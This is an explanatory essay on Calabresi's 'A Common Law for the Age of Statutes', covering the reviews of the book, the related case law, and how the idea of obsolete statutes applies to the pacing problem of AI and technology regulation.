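# Calabresi's "A Common Law for the Age of Statutes" and law that lags behind AI

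## What Calabresi proposed in 1982

Guido Calabresi's *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes* (1982) is a work of American legal theory about laws that have outlived the reasons for them. Calabresi, then a professor at Yale Law School, proposed that courts should be able to revise an out-of-date statute (a law enacted by a legislature) much as they revise their own earlier decisions. The legislature would be free to overrule them afterwards. Many of his examples came from accident law. The problem he described has grown with artificial intelligence, which changes faster than legislatures write law for it. Lawyers call this mismatch the pacing problem.

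### Judge-made law and enacted law

Common law is the law that courts make by deciding cases. In a new dispute, a court looks at how earlier courts decided similar ones and tries to treat like cases alike. When circumstances have changed, it may extend, narrow or overrule the old rule without a legislative vote. Ronald Benton Brown (1983), in a review also titled *A Common Law for the Age of Statutes*, describes a gradual process in which each decision is one step.

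In *A Response to Statutory Obsolescence*, the Minnesota state senator Jack Davies (1979) ranked laws by who can change them: an agency, a court or the legislature can change an agency's rule; a court or the legislature can change a precedent; only the legislature can change a statute. The ranking rests on legislative supremacy, the principle that a constitutional statute binds the courts until the legislature changes it. A court may refuse to apply a statute that violates the constitution, but not one that is merely old and no longer makes much sense.

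Under the rule of contributory negligence, an injured person who was also careless recovers nothing. If courts had made that rule, they could replace it with one that divides the loss according to fault, but if a legislature had enacted it in the same words, they had to keep applying it even when they thought it unjust. Calabresi saw no good reason for this difference, since an old statute can be as poor a guide to what people want now as an old judgment.

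### How American law came to consist of statutes

The difference mattered little while statutes were few. The legal scholar Grant Gilmore traced how that changed in his 1979 article *Putting Senator Davies in Context*. Earlier English and American judges narrowly read statutes that departed from the common law. Legislative supremacy became unquestioned only in the late nineteenth century, when the industrial economy that followed the Civil War created problems that both reformers and bankers took to state legislatures. Even then, the statutes were loosely worded, and a legislature could correct a mistake the next year.

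That ended in the 1930s, when the New Deal brought a flood of legislation. Its drafters aimed for precision that left judges little room to adjust the text later. By the 1950s American law was mainly statutory, many of the 1930s statutes were already becoming outdated, and legislatures were too busy to make any but the most urgent revisions. In his 1977 book *The Ages of American Law*, Gilmore called this surge of legislation an "orgy of statute making", a phrase Calabresi adopted.

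*Calabresian Sunset* (Hutchinson and Morgan, 1982), a long review of Calabresi's book, gives some idea of the scale of legislation. By 1947, Justice Felix Frankfurter reported, almost every dispute that reached the Supreme Court involved a statute. Members of Congress introduced more than 26,000 bills in 1975. New York's legislature of 1977–78 faced nearly 40,000 proposals and enacted 1,758 of them.

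Calabresi was concerned with not only the volume of statutes but also legislative inertia, the tendency of a statute to survive because repeal takes effort and votes, whether or not the statute still has support. He largely took inertia as given, and reviewers explained how it works. Richard Neely (1982), a judge on West Virginia's highest court who had once sat in the state's legislature, did so in *Obsolete Statutes, Structural Due Process, and the Power of Courts to Demand*. He explained that legislators dare not refuse organised interests openly, so they build a committee system that blocks bills for them. Each member can then privately favour a bill that never gets through the system. If an organised group opposes a change, Neely put the odds at a hundred to one in favour of leaving things as they are. Inertia results in statutory obsolescence, where a statute stays in force after the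 circumstances or the support that justified it have gone.

### The two tests

Calabresi had previously worked on torts, the law of compensation for injuries, and was known for his economic studies of how the law spreads the cost of accidents. As a young lawyer he had clerked for Justice Hugo Black. He first presented the book's argument in the Holmes Lectures at Harvard in March 1977. Two years later, he published a comment on Davies's related Minnesota bill in volume 4 of the *Vermont Law Review*. The book was published in 1982.

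Under Calabresi's proposal, a court asks two questions about an ageing statute. The first is whether the statute fits the law around it, which Calabresi called the legal landscape, or sometimes the fabric or the topography. In *Common Sense About the Age of Statutes*, a review for the Michigan Law Review, Steve MacIsaac (1983) lists the parts of this landscape as decided cases, other statutes, administrative rulings, jury verdicts, patterns of enforcement and scholarly criticism. Constitutional principles count too. For example, a cap on what a widow may recover for her husband's death might be inconsistent with newer decisions that have widened recovery for every other kind of injury.

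The second question is whether the statute would still command legislative support. In a footnote that MacIsaac quotes, Calabresi defines the majority's preference as whatever a current, representative legislature would decide if it gave the question its full attention. Opinion polls do not settle that, and neither does the legislature's silence, since a legislature can stay silent through inertia alone.

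A statute has to fail both tests. Hutchinson and Morgan at one point define obsolescence by lack of support alone, but Calabresi, as quoted by MacIsaac, describes statutes that "not only could not be reenacted but also do not fit". So an unpopular statute that still fits the rest of the law stays in force, and its opponents must take their case to the legislature. A statute that doesn't fit also stays in force if the legislature plainly still wants it. Legislatures are entitled to make exceptions, and the sponsors of some statutes intend them to clash with existing law.

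The order of the questions, fit before support, also matters. Calabresi conceded that nobody would choose judges to detect what the current majority wants. Their skill lies in comparing rules and spotting the one that doesn't fit with the others. But he thought the legal landscape was rough evidence of what people want, because many judges, juries and legislatures had built it up over a long time. A court that begins with fit therefore has some evidence when it turns to support, though in the end it must guess. He argued that common-law courts already make such guesses when they decide how far to change a rule.

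Calabresi admitted that this scheme does not cover one kind of statute. Most laws either attract related rules or fit the rest of the law less and less well, but a few do neither. Later law does not support such a statute, so its only authority is the vote of a long-dead majority, yet a court that wants to discard it has no legal trend to cite. In a passage that Neely quotes at length, Calabresi asks whether that vote is enough, and for how long, but does not answer.

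### What a court may do, and what it may not

Calabresi started with a presumption he called a retentionist bias, under which old statutes remain in force, other things being equal. A statute's age matters but is never decisive. The presumption weakens when technology, social life or ideas have changed since the statute passed, when the statute raises constitutional doubts, or when a legislature passed it in a hurry to meet a crisis. One of his examples of a crisis law was emergency rent control, and a reader may suspect that his policy views influenced the choice.

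A court that finds a statute fails both tests has several options. It can modify the statute as it would a precedent, if it can see what rule would fit. It can refuse to apply all or part of the statute. Or it can press for a second look, which makes the legislature reconsider the statute and either re-enact it or let it lapse. The court might enforce the statute one more time and announce that reconsideration is due or, more forcefully, say what it will do if the legislature does not act. Calabresi thought such threats were perhaps the most useful tool. A court can also apply a new rule only to future cases, to protect people who relied on the old one.

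Each of these steps shifts what Calabresi called the burden of inertia. Ordinarily, those who want an old statute changed have to get a bill through the committees, while their opponents need only wait. After the court has acted, those who want the old rule back must get the legislature to restore it. Calabresi wanted courts to place the burden on whichever side could more easily get a legislature's attention, because he reasoned that a well-connected group that loses in court will go to the legislature and make it decide.

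If the legislature re-enacts the statute, the court must apply it, however badly it fits, unless the constitution forbids it. A court may not strike down a statute because the judges think it unwise or because it has reached a fixed age. MacIsaac adds that Calabresi confined the power to the highest court of each jurisdiction, so that trial judges could not each use it.

### The railway workers' statute

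Calabresi returned several times to the Federal Employers' Liability Act of 1908, which governs injuries to railway workers. In Gilmore's account, judges in the late nineteenth century had made it almost hopeless for an injured worker to sue an employer. Reformers responded with workers' compensation statutes, under which factory workers gave up the right to sue in exchange for fixed payments that required no proof of fault. Railway workers stayed outside that system. The 1908 Act let them sue for full damages and removed the employers' traditional defences, but they still had to prove that the railway had been negligent. Congress extended the same terms to seamen in the Jones Act of 1920.

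By the middle of the century the negligence requirement looked odd. A court asking in 1949 whether it fit the surrounding law would have seen that workers' compensation statutes for factories did not require proof of fault, and that accident law was moving slowly towards liability without it. There was a respectable argument for keeping the requirement, since the Act gave railway workers the chance of a full jury award, which factory workers had lost. A judge would have had to decide whether the requirement was a leftover or part of a bargain that still made sense.

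The next question is whether the requirement still had support. Calabresi did not accept that Congress was content with the requirement just because it had not removed it from the Act. He attributed the inaction to interest-group politics and called inertia "a fact of life in this area". The court would have had to estimate what Congress would do if it gave the subject its full attention. A judge considering the fault requirement alone might well have concluded that a new Congress would not enact it, though the evidence would have been thin.

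The Supreme Court kept the word "negligence" but let case after case go to the jury on slight evidence of fault, until, in Gilmore's account, the test was indistinguishable from liability without fault. Calabresi, a former clerk of Justice Black's, regarded this as misreading. According to Hutchinson and Morgan, he used that word for Black's approach in *Wilkerson v. McCarthy* (1949).

With the power Calabresi proposed, the Court could have said openly that the fault requirement was obsolete and that railways would in future pay for injuries whether or not they were at fault. But that would have combined strict liability with unlimited damages, which workers' compensation had been careful to avoid, and a court is badly placed to draw up a schedule of fixed payments. Calabresi suggested that a court in that position could threaten to adopt a rule that also did not fit the rest of the law,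 in order to push the legislature to act. The railways, which until then had not needed to do anything, would have had a strong reason to ask Congress for a proper compensation scheme. If Congress had instead re-enacted the negligence requirement, the Court would have had to enforce it faithfully.

Congress does sometimes respond to the courts. In a parallel series of cases during the 1950s and 1960s, the Supreme Court let harbour workers recover full damages that their employers ultimately paid, although a 1927 statute had limited what those employers owed. Congress rebuked the Court by amending the statute in 1972.

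### The responses Calabresi rejected

About half of the book covers other ways of dealing with old statutes. Courts already used some of them, and the most drastic was to declare the statute unconstitutional. Gilmore, who credits Calabresi with pointing out this practice to him, gives the nineteenth-century birth-control statutes as an example. Connecticut banned the use of contraceptives in 1879. In *Poe v. Ullman* (1961), the Supreme Court plurality, quoted in National Review, could find only one prosecution under the ban in more than three-quarters of a century, a test case against two doctors and a nurse. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), Justice William O. Douglas wrote for the Court that the ban violated a right of marital privacy. Sunstein (2003), in *What Did Lawrence Hold?*, reads *Griswold* as a decision against a law that no longer matched what the public believed.

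If Sunstein is right, the constitutional ruling went further than the complaint required. A ruling of obsolescence would have let Connecticut pass the ban again if its legislators were willing to vote for it, but the constitutional ruling ruled that out. Anyone who believes that the constitution protects marital privacy won't consider this a loss. Calabresi worried about statutes with no serious constitutional defect, where judges invoke equal protection (the guarantee that the law treats people alike) because they have no other tool. The legislature then loses a power it ought to have, and constitutional rights are distorted to fit these cases.

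Strained interpretation has the opposite weakness. Courts can do much to adapt a common law statute, which is worded so broadly that they are expected to develop its content case by case. The usual example is the Sherman Act, the federal antitrust law of 1890. MacIsaac thinks most statutes leave judges more room to interpret than Calabresi acknowledged. But judges cannot honestly read a statute that orders a particular result to mean anything else, and Calabresi saw no obvious place for them to stop once they allow themselves dishonest readings.

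Calabresi also considered what the constitutional scholar Alexander Bickel had called the passive virtues, the techniques a court uses to avoid deciding the main question. A court can call a statute too vague to enforce, but many outdated statutes are clear. It can also invoke desuetude, the doctrine that a statute loses force through long and open non-enforcement. Desuetude might have ended Connecticut's ban, but it doesn't apply to an obsolete statute that officials or private litigants still use regularly, as they did the railway workers' Act.

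The New Deal relied on administrative agencies to keep the law current. Congress would set broad aims, and experts would update the rules. Calabresi judged the results "a dismal disappointment". He argued that an agency knows its own statute too well, and the rest of the law too little, to notice that the two no longer fit together. Over time, it also tends to protect the businesses it regulates. He added that officials who answer to politicians become overconfident about what the majority wants and careless about consistency.

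Calabresi thought sunset laws, under which a statute expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it, were too mechanical, because a statute's age is a poor guide to whether it is still sound. He also expected renewal to become a formality. MacIsaac points out that Florida's sunset law had already ended the state's regulation of trucking, so this was not inevitable. Calabresi's objection to fixed dates led him to reject the twenty-year trigger in Davies's bill, which he otherwise admired. He found law revision commissions inadequate too, because they can only recommend changes, and the legislature that failed to revise the statute must still act on the recommendation.

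### The argument from candour

Calabresi thought that courts already had the power his doctrine described and were using it "badly and in hidden ways", so he did not present the doctrine as a large transfer of power. The railway cases supported him, as did *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), in which the California Supreme Court replaced contributory negligence with a rule dividing damages by fault. Judges had for a century read a section of the 1872 Civil Code as enacting the older rule, and bills to amend that section had failed in every regular legislative session since 1971. The majority reasoned that the Code had always left room for the common law to grow. Gilmore doubted that they quite believed this, because such a simple point would not have needed such an elaborate opinion. Still, he knew of no court that had ever said outright that it could nullify a statute on nonconstitutional grounds.

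Calabresi thought that concealing the real reason for a ruling did more harm than an open doctrine would. When a court gives a false reason, the legislature responds to that reason instead of the real one. In Brown's example, judges call an obsolete statute vague, and legislators must then write a replacement that is both modern and free of the supposed vagueness, when the court only wanted to know whether anyone still supported the law. Voters cannot follow what has happened, and a court caught pretending loses some of its authority for the next case.

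Calabresi allowed an exception to honesty for conflicts between basic values that a society could not bear to have stated plainly. "The Supreme Court must occasionally lie; the courts by and large should not," he wrote. An obsolete compensation statute clearly does not involve that kind of conflict.

Calabresi later became a federal appeals judge in New York. In an interview with Vittoria Barsotti in *A Scholar on the Bench* (2014), he described trying the second look himself. In *Quill v. Vacco* (1996), two colleagues struck down New York's ban on assisted suicide. He wrote separately that the court should return the statute to the legislature, warn that it might be unconstitutional, and let the legislators decide what to do. The Supreme Court reversed and upheld the ban. Calabresi was more cautious about statutes that were merely outdated, not constitutionally suspect. In the book, he had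 thought it desirable but not necessary for a legislature to grant courts the updating power expressly. He told Barsotti that as a judge he could use the power openly only if the legislature had given it to him, and that it had not.

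## The objection that only legislatures may change statutes

Calabresi wrote that he could not take a constitutional objection to his proposal "very seriously", but several reviewers did. Abner Mikva, a federal appeals judge and former congressman, complained that the doctrine confused Articles I and III of the Constitution, which set out the powers of Congress and the federal courts (quoted in MacIsaac). His complaint combines worries about elections, constitutional text, the purpose of slow legislatures and the competence of judges, and Calabresi answered some of these better than others.

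### Who has the last word in practice

The democratic objection is that unelected judges would set aside laws that elected representatives passed. Calabresi answered that the legislature could always overrule the court.

Hutchinson and Morgan thought this reply contradicted the rest of the book. Calabresi argues that courts should act because legislatures are too clogged to repeal old statutes, but his defence assumes that those legislatures can overrule the courts. The committees that blocked repeal of the old statute may also block attempts to change the judges' replacement. Neely, who supported the proposal, conceded that once a court strikes down an old statute on a social question, judge-made law will probably govern the subject for a long time.

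Hutchinson and Morgan's test case was *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979). Brian Weber, a white factory worker, challenged a training programme that reserved half its places for Black workers. The Supreme Court read the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to permit the programme, and Justice Harry Blackmun was reassured that Congress could change the law if the Court had misjudged the political will. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought the ruling almost as hard to reverse as a constitutional one, because Congress was unlikely to legislate on affirmative action either way.

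Calabresi's reply depends on the losing side being able to get a bill heard, so it fails when the losers are scattered or legislators would rather avoid the subject. The objection is weaker against a court that only issues a warning, because the enacted rule stays in force while the legislature decides.

Neely noticed another drawback. Bills often pass in packages, in which one interest group accepts another's law in return for its own. If a court removes one of those laws, the group that bargained for it has to make a second concession to get it back. Neely thought this problem manageable because legislatures revisit special-interest laws fairly often and obsolescence is worst in general social legislation. He endorsed the proposal but called his enthusiasm "reserved".

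### The constitutional text

Under Article I of the Constitution, a bill becomes federal law when both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it, or when Congress overrides a veto. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that repeal must follow the same procedure. In *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998), it refused to let the president cancel individual items in a statute, even though Congress had voted to give him that power. A federal judge who declares a statute obsolete does not follow this procedure.

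In an addendum to Hutchinson and Morgan's review, the Columbia law professor Alfred Hill noted that Calabresi's brisk dismissal of the constitutional objection covered only a scheme in which the legislature had expressly delegated the power. Calabresi wrote that whether courts could take the power for themselves was a "much more serious" question and not yet ripe for discussion. Hill could not tell whether the book urged them to do so. Calabresi later insisted on a legislative grant. In remarks published after a 2009 conference and quoted by the law professor Josh Blackman, he described that requirement as central to the book.

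The argument from candour does not overcome this objection, and Hill has the stronger case. Judges of earlier centuries who changed the common law while claiming only to apply it had the power to change it, even though they hid it. Hill argued that judges who bend a statute are hiding that they have no such power, and that they can't acquire it by pointing out how long they have been doing so.

The objection defeats the proposal in federal court unless Congress consents, but it is weaker in state court, though still serious. Article I governs Congress, and although state constitutions set similar procedures for passing bills, each state's highest court has the final say on what its own constitution allows. State courts also have a general power to make common law, which federal courts have lacked since *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938), and in many states voters elect the judges. Neely observed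 that federal courts were cautious about striking down special-interest laws, while state courts relying on their own constitutions could be "quite unpredictable".

### Inertia and silence

Some defenders of legislative supremacy see inertia as a safeguard. Neely complained about inertia, but he also compared a legislature to a local health department, which prevents far more illness than doctors cure. He thought most people who ask for a new law want something at everyone else's expense. Divine (2015), in *Statutory Anachronism as a Constitutional Doctrine*, cites law professor Samuel Estreicher's argument that the procedures that make a bill hard to pass are also meant to govern its repeal, and that a group that has won under them may be entitled to keep what it won.

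MacIsaac doubted that old statutes survive through neglect at all. In his view, most of them take from one group to give to another, and the group that gains defends the law for the same reasons it sought it. Rent control is an example. If a court sends such a statute back to the legislature, the same lobby will defend it and the legislature will probably keep it.

Davies gave good reasons to think that a legislature's silence about an old statute is weak evidence of consent. Legislators mostly respond to requests, and Minnesota had 201 legislators for 3.4 million citizens. People harmed by an old statute seldom ask for a change, partly because of how lawyers earn their fees. When a court changes a rule, the new rule normally applies to the case in front of it, so the client has a reason to pay for the argument. An amendment applies only to later events and does nothing for someone who has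 already lost money. Fewer than 300 of Minnesota's roughly 9,200 lawyers had registered as lobbyists.

Some legislatures have also stopped working. Calabresi's example, which Divine recounts, was Washington, D.C., when it had no elected local government. The city was mainly Black, but its laws had to go through a committee of the House of Representatives whose members were largely white and from rural districts. Few people would defend that requirement as a safeguard. Ordinary slowness is different, and a court that wants to act needs evidence of something worse than a stalled bill.

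### Whether judges can tell

MacIsaac thought judges who honestly tried to apply Calabresi's support test would have to study committee politics, interest groups and why earlier bills failed, and they don't have that information. When a statute deals with several issues at once, there may be no single majority preference to find. He suspected that the test was "mere window dressing" and that judges would really decide by how well a statute fit the rest of the law, for which Calabresi had listed considerations without explaining how to apply them.

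When the Supreme Court decided *Weber* in 1979, some judges and scholars saw the Civil Rights Act as part of a campaign to improve the position of Black Americans, while others saw it as a ban on every racial preference. A judge looking for the surrounding trend could have found either. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote in dissent that as a member of Congress he would have been inclined to vote for the majority's result, but that the statute forbade it. Calabresi's test would require a judge to separate how he would vote from what the statute says, and then to decide how Congress would vote.

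MacIsaac allowed that single-issue statutes are easier, such as a cap on damages for a death or a "guest statute", which restricts a passenger's right to sue a careless driver who gave a free ride. A rough guess may be good enough in these cases, as Calabresi said, because the legislature can correct a mistake without disturbing anything else. But MacIsaac did not think they justified a new balance between courts and legislatures. He called the doctrine "too big for the small problems, and too small for the big problems". His point about the big problems is hard to answer, though his point about the small ones is harsh on the people those statutes injure.

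### The Minnesota bill

Davies proposed that the legislature give judges the authority to change old statutes. His idea came from *Welsh v. United States* (1970), a case about a man who opposed all war but would not sign a draft form that attributed his belief to religious training. The statute exempted only religious objectors. Four justices stretched the wording to include him, and three said it plainly left him out. Justice John Harlan agreed with the three about the wording, but considered the exclusion unconstitutional and extended the exemption to cover Welsh. Davies wanted judges to be able to repair an old statute without having to strain its wording or find it unconstitutional.

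Davies introduced the Nonprimacy of Statutes Act in the Minnesota Senate in 1979. For its first twenty years, a statute would bind the courts as statutes do now. After that, courts could limit, extend or overrule it as they do a precedent, though Davies expected them to keep giving it more respect than an old judgment. Once a court had changed a statute, the changed version would be the law until the legislature confirmed, amended or rejected it. An amendment would restart the twenty-year period if it significantly altered the statute's policy, but not if it was merely technical.

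Davies admitted that he chose twenty years partly by guessing where his colleagues would compromise. But he also wanted a long first phase because groups that give something up in a legislative bargain need to know that the bargain will last. Twenty years of protection addresses much of Neely's worry about packages.

The power covered only private law, which Davies defined broadly enough to include labour relations and environmental rights as well as contracts, property and marriage. He left out taxes, crime, elections, welfare programmes, insurance and securities regulation. The first draft also let courts change the rules on who qualified for workers' compensation, but not the level of benefits. While Davies was writing his article, a ban on modifying any number in a statute replaced that provision, in response to worries about certainty. The ban makes sense, since a judge has no legal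 standard for choosing between a $50,000 limit and a $500,000 one. But it also prevents courts from updating damages caps that inflation has eroded, which are among the clearest cases of statutory obsolescence.

Davies's main example was a Minnesota statute that protected a debtor's entire home from creditors, whatever it was worth. In 1889 the state's supreme court said such a law could "permit great moral frauds", but that only the legislature could fix it. In 1967 the court said it had deplored the resulting injustices for more than a hundred years, and reluctantly applied the statute again. Within a few years, the state senate defeated two bills to correct the exemption in floor votes. Opponents of the bills described widows and orphans losing their homes to banks, while supporters described fast-talking stock promoters who hid their money in their houses. Davies thought a court could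 do better with the facts of real cases, and could distinguish a farmer whose crops had failed from a debtor who had rushed to pay off a mortgage to keep money from creditors.

The story supports the bill less than Davies supposed. The legislature had recently considered the question and voted to leave the exemption alone, and under Calabresi's support test those votes count in the statute's favour. Davies could reply that a ruling against one dishonest debtor needs less public support than a general limit does. That would justify narrow exceptions, but hardly a judicial decision to overrule the exemption.

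Davies's other example is more convincing. An old Minnesota statute prevented courts from implying any warranty in a sale of land, while courts elsewhere were beginning to require that houses be fit to live in. In 1971 the legislature added two words, so that the ban covered only implied warranties "of title", and left the rest to the courts. The bill passed easily, which shows that legislators may be happy to hand a subject back to judges when someone asks. But Minnesota's statutes then ran to 6,700 pages, and Davies thought it hopeless to go through them section by section.

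On the separation of powers, Davies argued that because a legislature may write an expiry date into a statute, it may also take the smaller step of letting courts revise the statute after a certain date. Hutchinson and Morgan wanted the public or its representatives to make any such choice openly, and they agreed that his bill met that condition. In a state, legislative consent therefore largely answers the democratic and constitutional objections, but it does not make judges better at measuring support. A federal version would be more doubtful because the Court rejected a presidential power in *Clinton* even though Congress had consented to it.

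There is no sign that the bill became law. Hill predicted in 1982 that legislatures were unlikely to delegate the power, because pressure groups of the left, right and centre would each fear for the statutes they valued.

### Desuetude in West Virginia

Neely tried to lay the groundwork for the doctrine in his own court. In *State ex rel. S.M.B. v. D.A.P.* (1981), the West Virginia court struck down a statute that gave an unmarried mother only three years from a child's birth to bring a paternity suit. The ruling rested mainly on equal protection, but the court added a paragraph about "structural due process", the idea that a law may be rational when a legislature passes it and become irrational as society changes. In his review, Neely explained that he wanted the idea to give citizens a constitutional right to have the legislature reconsider obsolete laws, which it could still re-enact.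 He called the paragraph a "throw-away line", put there for a later case that would need it, which was odd because the doctrine's main attraction was candour.

The same court considered an old statute again in *Committee on Legal Ethics v. Printz* (1992), with Neely writing the opinion. A lawyer faced discipline for offering to forgo criminal charges if an embezzler repaid the money, an offer the statute made unlawful. The court held that the prohibition had lapsed through desuetude, and set three conditions for finding that a statute has lapsed this way. The statute must forbid something that is wrong only because the law forbids it. People must have violated it openly and pervasively for a long time. And officials must have had a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it.

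These conditions avoid most of the guesswork that MacIsaac complained about. A court can look for prosecutions and open violations without predicting a vote or surveying all of the law. But the conditions also leave desuetude with the narrow reach for which Calabresi had rejected it. Hill had accepted much the same limit. A colleague, Bruce Ackerman, had suggested that courts might infer a legislature's consent from its long silence. Hill thought this might work for a statute that nobody enforced, but not for one that still had defenders able to block its repeal.

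Even long non-enforcement can be a poor sign that a statute is obsolete. In *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953), the US Supreme Court considered laws of 1872 and 1873 that barred Washington restaurants from turning customers away because of their race. The Court held that generations of non-enforcement had not repealed the laws, and that the city could prosecute a restaurant that refused to serve Black customers. A court in 1930, for example, might well have found that these laws neither fit the surrounding law nor had much support.

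### From Hively to Bostock

The most open judicial defence of updating a statute came in 2017. Kimberly Hively, a mathematics teacher at an Indiana college, said the college had denied her promotion and dismissed her because she was a lesbian. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate "because of sex" and does not mention sexual orientation. The federal appeals court in Chicago ruled for her by eight to three, according to the ABA Journal's *Title VII protects gay workers, 7th Circuit rules*.

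Chief Judge Diane Wood, writing for the majority, relied on the Supreme Court's earlier decisions about sex stereotyping and same-sex harassment. Judge Richard Posner agreed with the result but not her reasoning. He wrote that in 1964 "sex" meant being a man or a woman, that Congress had almost certainly not been thinking about homosexuality, and that the judges were giving the word a meaning the Congress of 1964 would not have accepted. He called this "judicial interpretive updating", or "making old law satisfy modern needs and understandings". He cited the Sherman Act as a precedent, since courts had long read it in light of modern economics.

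Judge Diane Sykes, writing for the three dissenters, answered that a court must read a statute as a reasonable person would have understood it when Congress passed it. She argued that changing that meaning to suit new social conditions amends the statute, which only Congress may do. In her view, the majority and Posner had both changed the statute's meaning in this way, though only Posner admitted it.

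Posner met Calabresi's demand for candour, but he called the change interpretation. Calabresi wanted interpretation to look backwards and any updating to happen separately, under its own name. In the 2009 remarks, Calabresi said that an interpreting judge should be an "honest agent" of the legislature that passed the law. Posner also skipped the question of current support, which was hard here because bills to protect gay workers had failed in Congress many times. Blackman, a hostile critic, argues that the comparison with the Sherman Act fails because Congress left the courts to develop antitrust law and never did so with Title VII. His objection is fair and follows Calabresi's own account of when courts have the power to update statutes.

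Three years later, the Supreme Court reached Hively's result on different grounds. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for six justices that the ordinary meaning of the 1964 text already covered such cases. An employer who dismisses a man for being attracted to men, but would keep a woman attracted to men, has dismissed him partly because of his sex. Gorsuch considered it irrelevant that few people in 1964 expected the statute to apply this way. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, compared the opinion to a pirate ship sailing under a textualist flag and said the majority was really updating an old statute to match current values. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in a separate dissent that the change was for Congress to make.

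If Gorsuch's reading is right, the Court did not update the statute, and the objection about legislative supremacy does not arise. If Alito is right, *Bostock* is an example of the subterfuge Calabresi complained of. Either way, the majority felt it needed a textual argument, and none of the nine justices defended updating as a legitimate judicial power.

### The Voting Rights Act

Another Supreme Court decision is closer to Calabresi's second look. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 used a formula to determine which states and counties needed federal approval to change their voting rules. Congress renewed the Act in 2006 with the formula unchanged, though the data behind it were decades old. In *Northwest Austin v. Holder* (2009), the Court declined to rule on the formula's validity but warned that it might no longer reflect current conditions. Congress left the formula in place, and the Court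 struck it down in *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013).

The constitutional scholar Philip Bobbitt remarked that this reasoning was "not so very far from" Calabresi's. Divine develops the comparison and finds a limited constitutional doctrine about outdated statutes in *Shelby County* and some older cases. It lets a court act only if the statute comes close to a constitutional limit, or if the constitutional text invites a judgment about current standards, as the ban on "cruel and unusual" punishment may. The court also needs a reason such as an earlier warning that the legislature ignored or a legislature unable to do its job, and it must rule narrowly enough to leave room for a new law.

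The 2009 warning does resemble the second look. But Calabresi would have let Congress restore the old rule by voting for it again, and after *Shelby County* Congress cannot bring back the old formula. It would have to write a new one from current data, and more than a decade later it had not done so. Congress had also recently taken a second look in 2006, when the Senate approved the renewal by 98 votes to none, and under Calabresi's scheme a recent re-enactment ends the matter. The Court answered that Congress could not have chosen the same formula if it had started afresh. At the 2009 argument, Justice Antonin Scalia asked whether any incumbent would ever vote against renewing the Act. His point has some force, but if judges may treat a unanimous vote as evidence of inertia, it's hard to see how a legislature could prove that it meant what it enacted.

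### How far the courts have gone

Divine concluded in 2015 that American courts had never adopted Calabresi's doctrine for ordinary statutes, and neither *Hively* nor *Bostock* changed that. In *Hively*, Posner wrote only for himself, and he retired a few months later. The powers courts openly accept are narrower. They develop common law statutes such as the Sherman Act, where they can point to a delegation from Congress. They sometimes warn a legislature before striking down a law on constitutional grounds, and in West Virginia they may declare a criminal statute void after long disuse. An American judge who thinks a statute is obsolete can say so in an opinion, but must still apply it if it is constitutional, clear and still in use.

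## Using the proposal when technology outruns legislation

Calabresi had in mind statutes that took decades to go out of date, but many writers on technology worry about laws that are outdated almost as soon as they take effect. They call this the pacing problem. The legal scholar Gary Marchant helped establish the term with a 2011 essay collection, subtitled *The Pacing Problem*, that he edited with two colleagues. In 2020 he wrote that rapid progress would probably make any new regulation obsolete almost immediately.

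*A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change* (Salvador, 2026) sums up the usual reasons for treating technology as a special case. Legislators have to consult several disciplines to understand a new technology, which slows them down. They struggle to predict it because researchers are spread across many universities, companies and government bodies. New tools also help people build the next ones, so the pace of change keeps rising.

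The complaint that law lags behind technology is much older than computers. By 1858 American lawyers had two treatises on the legal problems of railways, as Bennett Moses notes in *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007). But most inventions cause no legal problems. Killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a new device, as Bennett Moses observes in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003). Anyone who says the law has fallen behind AI therefore needs to name the law and the problem.

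### Lingering statutes and short-lived ones

Salvador reviewed 62 works, published between 1930 and 2024, that describe legal rules as obsolete. Twelve are about how to remove outdated statutes, which was Calabresi's question, and Salvador considers Calabresi's book the most substantial of them. Thirty-six are about how to stop new rules from ageing so quickly. The other fourteen use the idea only to argue for changing a particular rule. Technology became the main concern after 2000, and 42 of the 50 works published since then discuss it. Salvador found the works by searching for "obsolete" and related words, so his counts show what scholars have worried about but are weak evidence of how fast laws age.

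The more recent scholars mostly want to make laws last longer. Some favour technology-neutral drafting, which avoids naming particular devices. Others prefer broad principles, expiry dates or compulsory reviews. Salvador argues that Calabresi's test of fit, which compares an old statute with the law around it, does not help drafters write durable laws. He also thinks the test is too loose to produce consistent decisions, which may partly explain the book's poor reception.

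Drafters can't use the test because Calabresi designed it for judges looking back at old statutes. The complaint about consistency is more serious, and MacIsaac had made much the same one in 1983. But Salvador's own definition would not make a judge's work easier. He calls a rule obsolete when changed circumstances have undermined its assumptions and made it less likely to have "predominantly desirable social effects". He accepts that people will disagree about which effects are desirable, whereas a judge applying Calabresi's test can at least point to cases and statutes.

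Still, Salvador's definition covers a problem that Calabresi's test can miss. One of his examples, taken from the legal scholar Kayleen Manwaring, is a New York rule that drivers must keep at least one hand on the steering wheel. The rule may be pointless in a car that drives itself, but it fits the surrounding traffic law well, because the penalties for bad driving also assume that a person is in control. When a technology makes a whole body of law out of date, no single statute stands out. A court using Calabresi's test might have to wait for newer law, such as a statute allowing driverless cars on the road, before the old rule stood out.

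### Who applies the idea to AI

Bennett Moses and Salvador discuss Calabresi by name but write about technology in general. Law & Liberty's essay *Does Common Law Survive the "Age of Statutes"?* also draws on him explicitly, and its subject is data privacy. It begins with *Carpenter v. United States*, a case about phone location records that the police had obtained without a warrant. At the 2017 argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch asked whether a customer could sue a thief who stole such data from the phone company. The essayist thinks courts might by now have recognised property rights in information if statutes on trade secrets, hacking and identity theft had not given people other legal claims.

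The essayist shares Calabresi's regret about the spread of statutes but does not think his proposal is "ripe for adoption". The essayist's complaint is that statutes have stopped the common law from growing, and giving judges power over old statutes would not directly fix that. The evidence that courts were heading towards property rights is thin, consisting largely of 99 cases in which judges used the phrase "stolen information". If the essayist is right, however, AI poses a further difficulty for Calabresi's test, because judges need a developed body of surrounding law to measure a statute against, and early AI statutes could keep them from building one.

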